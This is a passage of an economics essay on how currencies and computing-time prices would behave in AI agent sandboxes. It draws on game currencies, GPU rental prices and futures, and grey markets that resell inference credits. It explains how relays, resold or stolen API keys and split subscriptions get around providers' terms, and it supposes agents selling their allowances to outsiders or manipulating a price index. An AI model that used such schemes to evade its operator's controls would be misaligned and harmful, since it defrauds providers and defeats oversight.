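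Temporary sales are better evidence because they start and stop on known dates. The Nosy Gamer (2026) reported that the price of PLEX came back down in April 2026 when a sale ended in the store that accepts PLEX as payment. During the sale, each PLEX had bought more. In August the maker took 20% off Omega for people paying cash, which did not make PLEX any more useful, and The Nosy Gamer's *Flying Solo In EVE* (2026) reported no visible effect on the PLEX market.

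Google DeepMind has taken a minority stake in EVE's maker, now called Fenris Creations, and will test its models in an offline copy of the game, according to BlockchainGamer.biz's *Google DeepMind takes a minority stake in rebranded EVE dev Fenris Creations*. If nobody can buy PLEX for cash in that copy, its ISK will be a closed currency with no dollar price, even if the rules for mining, manufacturing and trade are unchanged.

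### The WoW Token and a change in what it could buy

World of Warcraft, a fantasy game made by Blizzard, has a similar item called the WoW Token (unrelated to tokens of text). A player in the United States buys one for $20 and sells it to another player for gold, the game's currency. Blizzard's *Trade a WoW® Token for Battle.net Balance* sets out the rules. The gold price follows supply and demand but is the same for everyone in a region at any moment. Sellers receive the amount they were quoted, even if the price changes before the token sells. A player who buys a WoW Token with gold can only redeem it, not resell it at a profit as players do with PLEX.

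Blizzard launched the WoW Token in 2015 at an initial price of 30,000 gold, which Blizzard Watch calculated as 1,500 gold per dollar. At first, buyers could redeem it only for 30 days of playing time. On 6 February 2017, according to *[Guide] WoW Game Tokens* on Blizzard's forum, the company added a second option, $15 of credit to spend on its other games and services.

Within a day, the North American price of a WoW Token rose from 60,000 gold to as much as 115,000, according to GameSpot's *WoW Token Prices Have Doubled To An All-Time High*. In Europe it rose from about 111,000 to as much as 200,000. The token still cost $20 in the United States, so each dollar now bought up to 5,750 gold, compared with 3,000 the day before. Both gold prices had begun to dip by the time GameSpot reported them, so part of the rise may have been an initial rush.

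The new option also let players convert dollars into gold and then into Blizzard credit, at a fixed loss of 25%. A player could buy a WoW Token for $20, sell it for gold, use the gold to buy another token and redeem that one for $15 of credit. The loss meant that nobody could profit by repeating the process. The currency remained one-way in the ECB's sense, because the credit only buys Blizzard's products.

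### The Linden dollar, a two-way currency

Second Life is a virtual world where users sell each other clothes, buildings and land for Linden dollars. They can buy and sell this currency for US dollars on an exchange called the LindeX. The ECB put trading on the LindeX at nearly $119 million in 2010. The exchange rate stayed at around 260 Linden dollars to the US dollar from 2009 to 2011, because Linden Lab, the company behind Second Life, issued more of the currency whenever demand rose. It also gave paying members 300 Linden dollars a week, worth about $1.15.

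The price of Linden dollars again had a ceiling but no floor, because Linden Lab's terms of service made them "not redeemable for monetary value from Linden Lab". We can't infer from three calm years what would have happened if everyone had wanted to sell. The ECB expected that a loss of confidence would make the currency's value fall suddenly, causing losses for its users but not affecting the real economy.

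Users had already lost real money because of events inside Second Life. Ginko Financial, a bank that operated there, offered depositors interest of up to 69.7% a year. It went bankrupt in August 2007, and users lost around $750,000. Linden Lab then banned anyone from offering interest without proof of a government registration or a financial charter.

Because Linden dollars could be exchanged for US dollars, the depositors lost real money, but the loss was too small to matter to anyone else. Even a few years later, all Linden dollars together were worth only tens of millions of US dollars. If companies held billions of dollars' worth of a sandbox currency, a similar loss would matter to others too, even under the same exchange rules.

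### Selling game money where the rules forbid it

Blizzard and EVE's maker both forbid players to sell game money for cash, but players do it anyway. Blizzard discussed the problem in 2023, when it brought the WoW Token to Wrath of the Lich King Classic, a re-release of an older version of the game (in May, according to Dot Esports). The developers had resisted the token for years because scarce gold was a large part of how people experienced the early game, but they concluded that they could not reduce the demand for gold. In a statement that Wowhead reproduced, they called the fight against illicit sellers and their bots "an unwinnable war", even though they reported closing 248,105 accounts on Blizzard's platform in two weeks.

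Nobody can work out a gold seller's chance of being caught from the number of account closures, because nobody knows how many sellers got away, and a seller who loses one account can open another. In November 2023 Blizzard limited purchases of WoW Tokens with gold to people who had paid cash for at least 30 days of playing time since 2017. This presumably made throwaway accounts more expensive. A sandbox operator would have a harder time deterring sellers, because starting a new agent may cost almost nothing. Shutting down the agents that sell currency would deter their owners only if the operator could identify them.

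Official sales of game money do hurt illicit sellers. If $20 buys 60,000 gold from a legitimate source, an illicit seller has to offer more gold for $20 to attract customers, so each hour of gathering gold earns less. Blizzard hoped this would drive some sellers out but did not expect it to end the trade. By then, the main game had had the WoW Token for eight years.

Enforcement can also depend on who breaks the rule. In August 2026 a popular EVE streamer, who won that year's award for the game's best video creator, ran ship giveaways that viewers had to pay to enter. The game maker's staff watched all twelve hours of the stream and traced where the items came from and went. They decided that the streamer had "absolutely exchanged spaceships for money" but was not running a business. The reported penalty was a seven-day ban. The Nosy Gamer remembered permanent bans as the usual punishment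 for a first offence and suspected favouritism. If a sandbox operator is this lenient with its most valued participants, they will have the lowest expected losses from illicit trade, and their costs will determine the edge of the price band.

An operator that gives every user an equal allowance, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, would face the same choice as the developers of the Classic games. It could ban sales of units and tolerate a black market of unknown size, or sell extra units openly and give up equal allowances.

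### How playing time resembles an agent's running time

An hour of running time keeps an agent active in a sandbox, much as a month of membership keeps a player active in EVE. Players can pay for membership with PLEX they buy using ISK earned in the game, and an agent might likewise pay for its own computing out of its earnings. In both cases, someone with dollars can buy a claim on active time and sell it to someone who has only the inside currency. The price shows how much work inside it takes to buy a given amount of active time. A sandbox currency that agents could exchange for running time might therefore behave somewhat like ISK or gold. Its value would shift quickly when the operator changed what a claim could buy, and agents might hoard claims that cost nothing to keep.

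But people play games for pleasure and have limited time to play. The owner of a profitable agent would want to run more copies as long as each earned more than it cost, so demand for running time probably responds much more strongly to price than demand for game time does. The closest thing in EVE is multi-boxing, in which one person plays several accounts at once. The Nosy Gamer expected the fall in the price of PLEX to lead to more multi-boxing.

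Playing time also has a single issuer. Only EVE's maker can sell time in EVE, and it sets the cash price. These games therefore provide good evidence of how inside prices react to new rules, but little evidence of how they react to a changing outside price. Computing time, by contrast, is sold by many companies at prices that move with demand across the economy. Suppose an operator promises one hour of computing for 100 units, and the market price of that hour doubles from $2 to $4. Each unit is now worth 4 cents instead of 2. The operator must either pay the difference or change the rate, which would pass the price increase on to everyone who holds the currency.

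Finally, human traders are slow. Regional price gaps in EVE lasted long enough for people to profit from them regularly, and agents would probably close similar gaps much sooner. Even the fastest trader could not have profited from the gap between the North American and European prices of the WoW Token, though, because players could sell WoW Tokens only within their own region.

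## Computing time, which cannot be stored

Dozens of companies rent out AI chips by the hour, whereas only EVE's maker can sell a month of play in EVE. The rental price can change by a fifth in a month. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia. The usual unit of trade is the GPU-hour, one hour's use of one chip of a stated model. Price reports in 2026 mostly cover the H100, which Nvidia released in September 2022, and the newer B200.

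### How a GPU-hour differs from an inference credit

Someone who rents a GPU-hour gets the use of a machine and chooses what to run on it. An inference credit buys output from one provider's models, run on whatever chips the provider chooses.

GPU rents and token prices can move in opposite directions. Suppose an H100 rents for $3 an hour and produces 2 million tokens in that time, so the hardware costs $1.50 per million tokens. If better software doubles the output and the rent rises to $4, the cost falls to $1. Average model prices fell 39% in November 2026 while GPU rents rose, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). The average weights each model by the tokens it sells, so part of the fall may come from customers switching to cheaper models.

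At least over a few months, we can therefore infer little from a close price link for GPU-hours about the link for credits, which also face limits on resale.

### Why nobody can stockpile hours

If nobody uses a chip between two and three o'clock, the owner can't sell that hour at four. Because computing time can't be stored, its price today and its price for later delivery aren't linked in the way they are for most goods.

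Suppose some copper costs $100 today, and keeping it for six months costs $3 in storage and interest. If buyers offered $110 for delivery in six months, traders would buy copper now, store it, deliver it and keep $7. Their purchases would raise today's price, and their promises to deliver would lower the six-month price, until the two prices were at most $3 apart. An expected shortage therefore raises the price of copper before it arrives.

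GPU-hours can't be stored, so a trader who expects an hour to cost $5 in April can't buy one for $3 in October and keep it until then. The October price can stay at $3 while people agree to pay $5 for April, because nobody can make a safe profit from the difference.

Electricity has the same problem, so nobody has a stock to release when demand jumps. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, cites research in which electricity prices briefly exceeded 100 times their normal level. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, pointed to electricity as a precedent in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) and asked whether computing power can be stored.

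An agent answering a customer needs computing time when the customer asks, but some buyers can choose when to run their jobs, which should make such spikes less extreme. A company that has to process a million documents by Friday can run the job whenever hours are cheapest, even if that is days early, and store the results.

Arbitrage across a sandbox boundary is still possible, because a trader can rent a chip outside and let an agent inside use it during the same hour. The trader loses only the time the chip spends idle. If finding a customer takes six minutes of each one-hour rental, 10% of the computing time is wasted, and the inside price must be about 11% above the outside price for the trader to break even, assuming no other costs. If each customer stays for a day, the same six minutes waste only 0.4%. Prices inside and outside can therefore be close at any given moment, even though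 neither is a good guide to next month's price.

### Reservations and chips as things to hold

Because computing time cannot be stored, a trader who wants to profit from a future rise in rents has to hold something else, such as a reservation, which is a contract for a chip's time over a fixed term. EconoTimes' *Nvidia's B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) describes rental data that cover one-year and two-year terms as well as spot access, meaning use now at the current price. Three months into a one-year reservation, a quarter of the hours are gone, whether or not the holder used them. The remaining hours can still gain value if rents rise, provided the contract lets the holder transfer them or rent them out.

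Buying the chip gives the owner every hour of computing time it will ever produce, but the chip becomes less competitive as newer ones come out. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) puts the 2025 price of a B200 at $40,000 and estimates that the price of a given amount of computing speed falls 30% a year.

A shortage can outweigh this for a while. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, on the Korean site iNews24, that H100 rents rose 22% in the month to 7 September 2026. 정 attributes the rise in rents for the four-year-old chip to companies that could not get enough of the newer ones. In 2025, Michael Burry, an investor who bets on falling share prices, had argued that big technology companies were overstating how long their chips would stay useful. At the September 2026 rent of $6.75 an hour, a B200 rented out around the clock would have earned back $40,000 in about eight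 months, before the costs of electricity and the rest of the server.

### What an hour costs

Most large rentals are private deals, so any published price covers only part of the market. Dina (2026) notes in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that two companies can pay very different rates for the same capacity without knowing it. 정's figures come from Ornn, a platform for trading computing power. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of actual transactions at neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI) with a sample of advertised rates. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" rental price instead, and includes the B300, a more expensive chip from the same family as the B200.

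| Date in 2026 | Measure | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | Ornn | $2.69 | | | |
| 7 September | Ornn | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | |
| Mid-October | Neocloud transactions | $2.74 | | | |
| 12–18 October | Median advertised rate | $3.53 | | | |
| 28 November | Implied price | | | $9.52 | $10.85 |

The measures differ too much to join into one series. The apparent 41% jump in the B200's rent from September to November is a comparison of figures from two different methods, and the median advertised H100 rate in October was 29% above the transaction index for about the same week. The price of an H100 hour outside a sandbox is therefore fairly uncertain. If a market inside a sandbox charged $3.20, an observer couldn't tell whether agents were paying too much or too little.

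### CME's planned futures and the regulator's doubts

CME Group, which runs exchanges for futures on commodities such as crude oil and corn, planned to start trading futures on rental prices for H100 and B200 chips on 5 October 2026. A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date. *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets each contract at 730 GPU-hours, about one month of one chip, and lists contracts for 36 consecutive months. A one-cent change in the hourly price changes the value of a contract by $7.30.

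The contracts settle in cash, so nobody delivers any computing time. The settlement amount depends on daily rental indexes from Silicon Data, a New York company. These indexes measure on-demand hourly rents at neoclouds and leave out the largest cloud companies, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*.

Suppose a developer will rent an H100 throughout March and buys a March contract at $3.00 an hour to guard against a price rise. If the contract settles at $3.50, the developer receives $365. If its own supplier also charges 50 cents more, the developer pays an extra $372 for the month's 744 hours, so the contract covers all but $7 of the increase. A data centre operator worried about falling rents could take the other side. CME's trading and settlement fees for a non-member on its main electronic platform come to $6.85, less than a cent per GPU-hour. The larger risk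 is that the developer's own rent rises by a dollar while the index rises by 50 cents.

In its August request for comment, the CFTC said that prices are set mostly in "opaque bilateral transactions", that dominant companies may have considerable pricing power, and that computing power may not yet be uniform enough for a futures market. It asked whether a company that rents out chips could influence such an index by changing its posted rates, or by moving capacity onto or off a platform that the index tracks.

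A thin rental market makes it easier to profit by manipulating the price index. In an invented example, someone holds 10,000 contracts that gain $730,000 in total when the index rises by ten cents. If overpaying by $1 an hour for 100,000 hours causes that rise, the scheme costs $100,000 and makes a net $630,000. The seller may even be a friend. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warned that related companies could trade with each other to create a false impression of demand, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026). Agents would make this easier, because one owner could set up hundreds of them to rent chips from each other if an index counted rentals inside a sandbox.

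金融界, a Chinese financial news site, also quotes Andrawes Bahou, head of the startup Compute Desk, who told the CFTC that indexes based on short-term rentals would very likely be manipulated. Bahou has a commercial interest, because Compute Desk publishes a rival index and, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), announced its own futures plan with Nodal Exchange in September. Supporters of CME's contracts have interests too. The trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data, according to CME Group's launch announcement (2026), and 金融界 reports that three DRW teams plan to trade products based on Silicon Data's indexes.

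On 21 September, the CFTC extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, citing "novel or complex" issues (金融界, *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*, 2026). By late October, it had received more than 100 responses to its request for comment (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026). On 4 November, CME agreed to a further 60 days, to about 8 January 2027, on the condition that no other regulated exchange could list similar contracts in the meantime. Trading is therefore unlikely to begin before early 2027.

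That condition reflects a complaint from August, when CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). In November, 金融界 still listed Kalshi and Intercontinental Exchange among companies that had announced plans for such products, so Kalshi's existing product may differ from the futures under review.

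### A proposal for futures on tokens

In March 2026, before CME announced its plan, Xing proposed futures on the tokens that AI models produce. A token from a weak model is worth less than one from a strong model, so Xing defines a Standard Inference Token as one produced by a model that scores at least 86% on MMLU (general knowledge), 67% on HumanEval (programming) and 92% on GSM8K (school mathematics). These were roughly GPT-4-Turbo's scores in January 2024.

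One contract would cover a million standard tokens and settle in cash against an index of providers' prices. Larger providers would count for more in the index, up to 30% each. Before averaging, the index would multiply each provider's price by the standard score divided by that provider's score, so that a more capable model's price counts as lower.

This quality standard is outdated. Leading models in late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4-Turbo, but scores on these tests cannot exceed 100%. If the adjustment used MMLU scores, it would reduce the price of a model with a perfect score by only 14%. Xing notes that prices for tokens of equivalent capability can already differ more than tenfold. An index that mixed basic and frontier models would mostly reflect which models were popular that month.

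The contracts would also be tiny. Xing's simulation starts from a long-run price of $2 per million tokens, so a contract would be worth about $2, compared with $2,190 for a CME contract at $3 an hour. A company spending $1 million a month on tokens would need half a million contracts. Making the contracts larger would easily fix this.

The simulation follows 10,000 possible price paths over three years. Prices tend to return to a trend that falls about 30% a year, but they also move randomly and jump suddenly an average of three times a year, mostly upward. Xing concludes that buying futures would cut the volatility of a company's token costs, measured by standard deviation, by 62% to 78%.

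Xing's results for the separate scenarios imply smaller reductions. In the baseline, hedging lowers the standard deviation of a year's costs from $1.80 to $0.65 per million tokens, a cut of 64%. For the other two scenarios, Xing reports that hedging lowers the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by 91% and 78%. These figures correspond to cuts in the standard deviation of 70% and 53%, so the range should be 53% to 70%.

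Both ranges depend on how closely a company's own price follows the futures price. In Xing's formula, the share of variance that hedging removes is the square of the correlation between the two prices, so the baseline result requires a correlation of about 0.93. The main open question is whether real companies would see a correlation that high, and a simulation that assumes a close relationship cannot test this.

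Xing raises three objections to futures on physical chips. A new generation of chips arrives every 18 to 24 months, so the chip in a one-year contract might be obsolete by delivery. Chips also differ in too many aspects of performance to standardise easily, and Nvidia has over 80% of the market for high-end AI chips, so its pricing decisions would largely set the price. Xing considers futures on chip time more feasible, but rapid ageing and Nvidia's dominance affect those too. CME's original schedule would have offered H100 contracts out to September 2029, seven years after the chip's release. Nvidia doesn't set rents directly, but its decisions about how many new chips to make, and when, can raise or lower them.

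Interest in tokens has continued anyway. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) reports that the center asked the CFTC in October to permit futures on GPU rents and token prices.

### Convertibility and verifiability

Computing time cannot be stored, but whether it can be traded across a sandbox's boundary depends on the sandbox. To sell a GPU-hour to an outsider, an agent has to receive the outsider's program and data and send back the results. Gates that inspect everything going in and out, which Tomašev and colleagues recommend for safety, would slow or stop these sales. The operator can rent chips from outside companies and sell the time to its agents, so computing time can enter the sandbox even if no agent may deal with an outsider.

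A renter can check a chip's speed fairly well by timing a calculation whose normal duration is known. The rest of what is rented is harder to check and compare. Rents for the same chip vary with its location, its connections to other chips and the terms of service. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* argues that prices need to be based on a "common, recomputable and trustworthy unit". It describes a Chinese unit, already used for billing, equal to one hour of computing at 312 trillion operations per second. A B200, at 2,250 trillion, would produce about seven of these units an hour.

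Such units make chips comparable in speed, but renters also pay for other features. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory, and in September it rented for 39% more. In the last week of November, the B200's implied rent rose 4.7% while the B300's fell 5.7%, so no fixed conversion rate between them could have matched their rents both before and after. If a sandbox sold standard units of speed, agents would probably choose whichever chip the conversion rate undervalued.

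### A public price without trade across the boundary

The price of computing time inside a sandbox may follow the outside price even if agents cannot trade it with outsiders, provided the operator can use its chips on either side. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) makes the same argument about cloud companies that also develop AI. Such a company should rent out a chip whenever its own work on that chip is worth less than the rent, so the least valuable hour it keeps for itself should be worth about as much as the rent.

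Suppose an operator has 1,000 H100s serving a sandbox, the outside rent is $3 an hour per chip, and agents are bidding the equivalent of $2. The operator earns more by moving some chips to outside customers. Agents then compete for fewer hours, and their bids rise towards $3. If bids reach $4, the operator moves chips back. The two prices move together even though no agent trades with an outsider, because the operator shifts chips to whichever market pays more. This doesn't happen if the operator has promised the chips to the sandbox, or runs the sandbox for research and doesn't mind losing money.

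A public index makes the comparison easier, though the operator could make it from its own rental offers. An index matters more when the operator writes it into the rules, for instance by selling an H100 hour at the price Silicon Data published that morning. The posted prices inside and outside then match, but supply and demand inside may not balance at that price. If the index is $3 an hour and the available hours would sell for $5 each on an open market inside, a queue forms, and agents near the front can sell their places. An hour inside then really costs $3 plus the price of a place. If the index excludes the sandbox's own rentals, a rush for computing time among agents doesn't change it, so outside prices affect inside prices but not the reverse.

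Publishing an index of outside rents is unlikely to move the price inside a sandbox if nobody can move chips between the two markets and no rule refers to the index. Mobile phones helped fishermen in Kerala close price gaps because the fishermen could also take their catch to a different market. An agent that knows the outside rent but can't rent there can at most cite it when bargaining. Agents also need an exchange rate to compare a dollar index with prices in a closed currency.

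An operator that ties its prices to an index takes on the index's weaknesses. A few suspicious trades at a small cloud company could raise the price of computing for every agent in the sandbox, even if nothing else had changed. Using an average of the last 30 days would help, because a one-day spike from $3 to $6 would add only ten cents to the inside price. However, the inside price would also take several weeks to reflect a real shortage.

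## Inference credits and API keys

An inference credit can usually still be used ten months after purchase, whereas a GPU-hour can't be saved for later. Credits are also easier to compare, since $1 of credit pays for $1 of inference at the provider's official prices. They are difficult to transfer because the main providers forbid customers to sell them, yet in 2026 resellers advertised access to the same models for between 2 and 70 cents per dollar of inference at official prices.

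### Balances, subscriptions and keys

People who trade "AI credits" may be trading any of four things. A prepaid balance is money that a customer has paid to a provider, which deducts the price of each request. A granted balance works the same way, except that the provider gave it away, often to attract a startup. A flat-rate subscription costs a fixed sum each month, such as $200, and lets the user run models up to some limit. An API key identifies the account that the provider should charge, so anyone who has the key can spend what the account holds, but the key has no value of its own.

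Ten people can hold copies of one key, but they all spend from the same balance. Some accounts have no prepaid balance because the provider bills them monthly, so anyone with a key to one can run up charges until the account reaches a spending limit or somebody notices. Kirk (2026), who works for the identity security company Okta, reports in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that one organisation's bill came to nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. A copied login session can give a thief similar access to a subscription.

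### What the providers' terms allow

OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) and Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) apply much the same rules to purchased and free credits. The terms from Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2024), cover only free promotional credits.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS promotional credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale or transfer | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, but one organisation's accounts may share |
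| Refund | None, unless the law requires it | None | None |
| Expiry | One year, unless stated otherwise | One year, or the date stated for free credit | The date stated with the grant |
| Ways to lose it early | Trying to sell it; suspension of the account | Closing the account | Selling or misusing it; AWS may also cancel it at any time |

OpenAI adds that credits give the holder no personal property right and that it does not recognise sales, gifts or trades. A buyer therefore has no claim against OpenAI if the seller keeps spending the credits. AWS can also make customers repay promotional credit they used in breach of its terms.

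By default, AWS promotional credit cannot pay for cryptocurrency mining or for Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for paying people to do small tasks. Either could turn free computing into something worth money elsewhere. But the terms of AWS's startup programme let credits pay for other companies' models on Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, so a startup can legally turn its credits into inference from several developers.

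Many smaller services have similar bans. For *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) read the terms of 62 AI services with free access and found that 50 restricted passing the service on to others. Some banned only commercial resale. The sample leans towards services with a resale problem, because the researchers chose ones that outside programmers had already repackaged.

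*KeyPooling* (2026) summarises OpenAI's terms as forbidding customers to buy, sell or transfer API keys but allowing them to build products for their own users. A sandbox operator might therefore hold one account, issue its own units to agents and pay for inference whenever an agent redeems a unit. Agents could trade the units with each other while the balance stayed in the operator's account. But if the units bought only raw access to the model, the provider might well consider this resale, which Anthropic restricts unless it has approved it.

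### How people sell a balance they cannot transfer

Suppose a startup has $10,000 of credit and needs only $3,000 of it. It gives a relay access to its account. The relay's customers send their requests to the relay's server, which passes them to the model through the startup's account and returns the answers. The provider deducts $7,000 of credit for these requests, the customers pay the relay, and the relay pays the startup. The startup never transfers the credit, so the provider's records show only that the startup used a lot of inference. To enforce its ban, the provider has to work out which requests the startup made for itself.

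Some sellers hand over the key instead. 元变量's *5毛钱“畅用”1亿额度，揭秘token灰产惊人内幕* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, explains that traders use different words for an official key and for access to an official account through a relay. A key sounds more genuine, but the seller may have sold the same key to several customers, who then compete for the same balance.

A relay operator can measure each customer's usage and cut off anyone who doesn't pay. This may be why a broker Lenhard contacted in *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (2026) sent a server address and no keys. The broker offered $100,000 of usage a day. Lenhard was writing for Vectoral, which sells security against this kind of abuse.

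Agents can still trade inference if a sandbox blocks transfers of credit but lets them contact outside servers. An agent could buy inference from a relay within seconds. It could also sell its own inference allowance by using it to answer outsiders' requests and taking payment in a stablecoin. If an operator gave 10,000 agents $50 of inference a month each, they could sell at most $500,000 a month, which is as much as Lenhard's broker offered to supply in five days. These sales probably wouldn't move outside prices much, but the operator would be paying for outsiders' inference.

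### What resold access costs

The most visible relays serve customers in China, where American providers ban the use of their models. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that, by one occupant's account, six of about 30 tenants in a Beijing office building were in this business. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, Lawfare, 2026) adds that such resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward requests through accounts registered abroad.

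These relays usually charge 1 yuan for $1 of inference, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet Tech星球 found one charging 0.18 yuan for the same amount, in *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*. Vectoral tracks 49 relays, and *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) lists the ten with the largest median discounts. The table converts yuan at seven to the dollar.

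| Seller | Advertised price | Cost of $1 of official value |
|---|---|---|
| Credit marketplace, August 2026 (Lenhard) | 30–80% off | 20–70 cents |
| Underground sellers, September 2026 (Kirk) | 70–90% off | 10–30 cents |
| Typical relay serving China, May 2026 (Qian) | 1 yuan | 14 cents |
| One cheap relay serving China (Tech星球) | 0.18 yuan | 2.6 cents |
| Ten cheapest of 49 relays, June 2026 (Lenhard) | 94–98% off | 2–6 cents |

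Lenhard's June article also mentions a package of $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, but it mistakenly gives the rate as "$0.13" of usage per dollar spent. The correct rate is 0.13 yuan per dollar of credit (425 / 3,333), which is just under 2 cents and fits the largest discounts in the table.

These are all asking prices, and how much anyone sold at them is unknown. Lenhard guesses that "tens of millions" of credits were on offer across the sites and forums in the August article. Buyers may also get a smaller discount than advertised. 元变量 priced a video model at a relay whose agent had promised 70% of the official price, but the relay's points system worked out at 78%, before a further multiplier that depended on the type of customer. The inference may also be worse than advertised. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that seven of ten low-price relays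 gave answers unlike the official model's, and that some relays reported far more input than the official service did.

In China, buyers whom a provider refuses to serve pay resellers far less than the official price, because the resellers have cheap supplies and compete hard. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) cites regional bans and official prices set for companies rather than students as reasons why people buy from resellers. An AI practitioner told Tech星球 that margins on inference from regular suppliers had fallen to about 30%, from over 50% in some earlier deals, and that some relays had closed within a week of opening.

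### Why resold access is so cheap

Lawful bulk discounts can explain roughly the first 30% off the official price. 元变量 reports that relays for video models can cut their costs to 68% of the official price and then charge about 70% to 74% of it. Their suppliers usually want 300,000 yuan in advance. Lenhard considers even a 40% discount very unlikely for anyone but a provider's top customers.

Granted credit can sell for much less. Kirk reports that Anthropic offers startups up to $100,000 in free credit and Google up to $350,000. A startup that can't use all of its grant before it expires gains from selling the rest at almost any price, as long as it covers the risk of getting caught.

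In an invented example, a startup has $100,000 of credit, needs $30,000 of it and sells the use of the other $70,000. If there is a 10% chance that the provider notices and cancels everything, the startup expects to lose $3,000 of credit that it needs. It would therefore want at least 4.3 cents for each dollar of credit it sells, and more if losing the account would disrupt its business. Someone who opened an account only to collect the grant has nothing else to lose and can sell for less, so low prices tend to drive out the more legitimate sellers, as in Akerlof's used-car market.

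AWS gives new customers $100 in credit. Kirk describes a reseller called Poison Claude that pooled such credits to sell access to Anthropic's models and had nearly 900 active users.

Resellers also split subscriptions. In Tech星球's example, a reseller shares each of 100 Claude Max subscriptions among 20 people, who each pay $50 a month, for a total of $100,000 a month. At $200 per subscription, a price that Qian gives, the reseller pays Anthropic $20,000 and keeps $80,000. This works only while most of the 20 people use little, because they share one allowance. Even a small share of a subscription can be a bargain, because the same usage would cost far more at per-token prices.

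According to Tech星球, 90% of people who buy a 199-yuan package never use it up. If the buyer of the 425-yuan package used only a tenth of it, each dollar of inference they used would cost 1.3 yuan instead of 0.13. Sellers may profit from the deepest advertised discounts because most buyers don't use everything they paid for.

Stolen access costs the seller almost nothing. Kirk analysed data that malware had taken from 5,871 computers and found thousands of valid login sessions for technology and AI companies, along with dozens of valid API keys. One software architect received a bill for $25,000 of usage that he had not authorised. The owner can cancel a stolen key at any time, so a thief has reason to sell it quickly and cheaply. Someone who buys credit with a stolen card has a similar reason to hurry, because OpenAI removes credit from an account when someone disputes the payment, according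 to its *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*. Qian found it hard to establish how much of the supply comes from fraudulent card payments, and nobody seems to have a good estimate for stolen keys either.

Relays may also make money from their customers' data. Several Chinese developers have said that relays offer cheap access mainly to attract customers, and make their real profit by selling logs of requests and answers, which are useful for training other models. Qian could not confirm that relays do this systematically. A partner in a site that tests relays told Tech星球 that most keep no logs because they know selling the data is illegal. If the developers are right, a relay could charge less than it spends on inference. An agent's owner would then be giving up business secrets in exchange for the lower price, possibly without knowing it.

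Finally, buyers expect a discount because a relay can disappear. Customers usually pay a relay in advance, so they hold a second kind of credit, which depends on the relay's honesty and on the provider continuing to tolerate the relay. 元变量 reports that a relay called ZooAPI kept offering a 10-yuan bonus to anyone who added 5 yuan, even as its service became unreliable. On 24 November its website went offline, and its operators closed the customers' chat group. Tech星球 reports that when a provider closes many accounts at once, a whole batch of relays can vanish. In May 2026 Shanghai police detained a relay operator and released the operator on bail after 37 days.

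### Which outside price a sandbox would follow

When a credit resells outside the sandbox for 10 cents on the dollar, most of the discount comes from the seller having got it free, stolen it or been about to lose it, not from value lost at the sandbox boundary. The price band depends on what the trader loses after buying the credit.

Suppose a relay charges 20 cents for $1 of inference, and agents lose a fifth of what they buy to outages and vanished balances. Usable inference then costs them 25 cents per $1 at the official price. If agents in a sandbox can reach the relay, nobody inside can charge much more than that for inference of similar quality. Inside prices would follow the relay's price from day to day, with the official price as the ceiling.

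If some owners refuse to use relays, perhaps to protect their data or their standing with the provider, their agents would keep paying the full price. The same sandbox could therefore have two prices for what looks like the same inference. An observer who saw only the average price might mistake a shift in purchases toward relays for a fall in the price of inference.

A provider's enforcement can therefore cause price shocks. If Anthropic closed enough accounts to double relay prices, the cost of usable inference in the example would rise from 25 to 50 cents inside the sandbox as well, even if official prices, chip rents and the sandbox's own rules stayed the same. A generous new grant programme for startups could lower the cost.

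### Expiry, price changes and retired models

A credit that expires in a month buys as much inference today as a new one, so it is worth less only to a holder who can't spend it in time. A company that spends $1,000 a month can use all of a $10,000 balance that expires in a year, but only $3,000 of one that expires in three months. The other $7,000 is worth to the company only what a reseller will pay for it. Lenhard found a Reddit advertisement that offered $10,000 of OpenAI credit at a discount and gave the expiry date, November 2026, in the title.

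Providers seem to enforce expiry strictly. In *Expired Credits Are Unacceptable and Bad Customer Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer complained of losing over $1,000. OpenAI's support team replied that it does not warn customers before credits expire and could not restore them. OpenAI also limits how large a balance each customer can hold, depending on past usage and payments. Hou and colleagues mention a service whose 250 free sign-up credits expire after 14 days.

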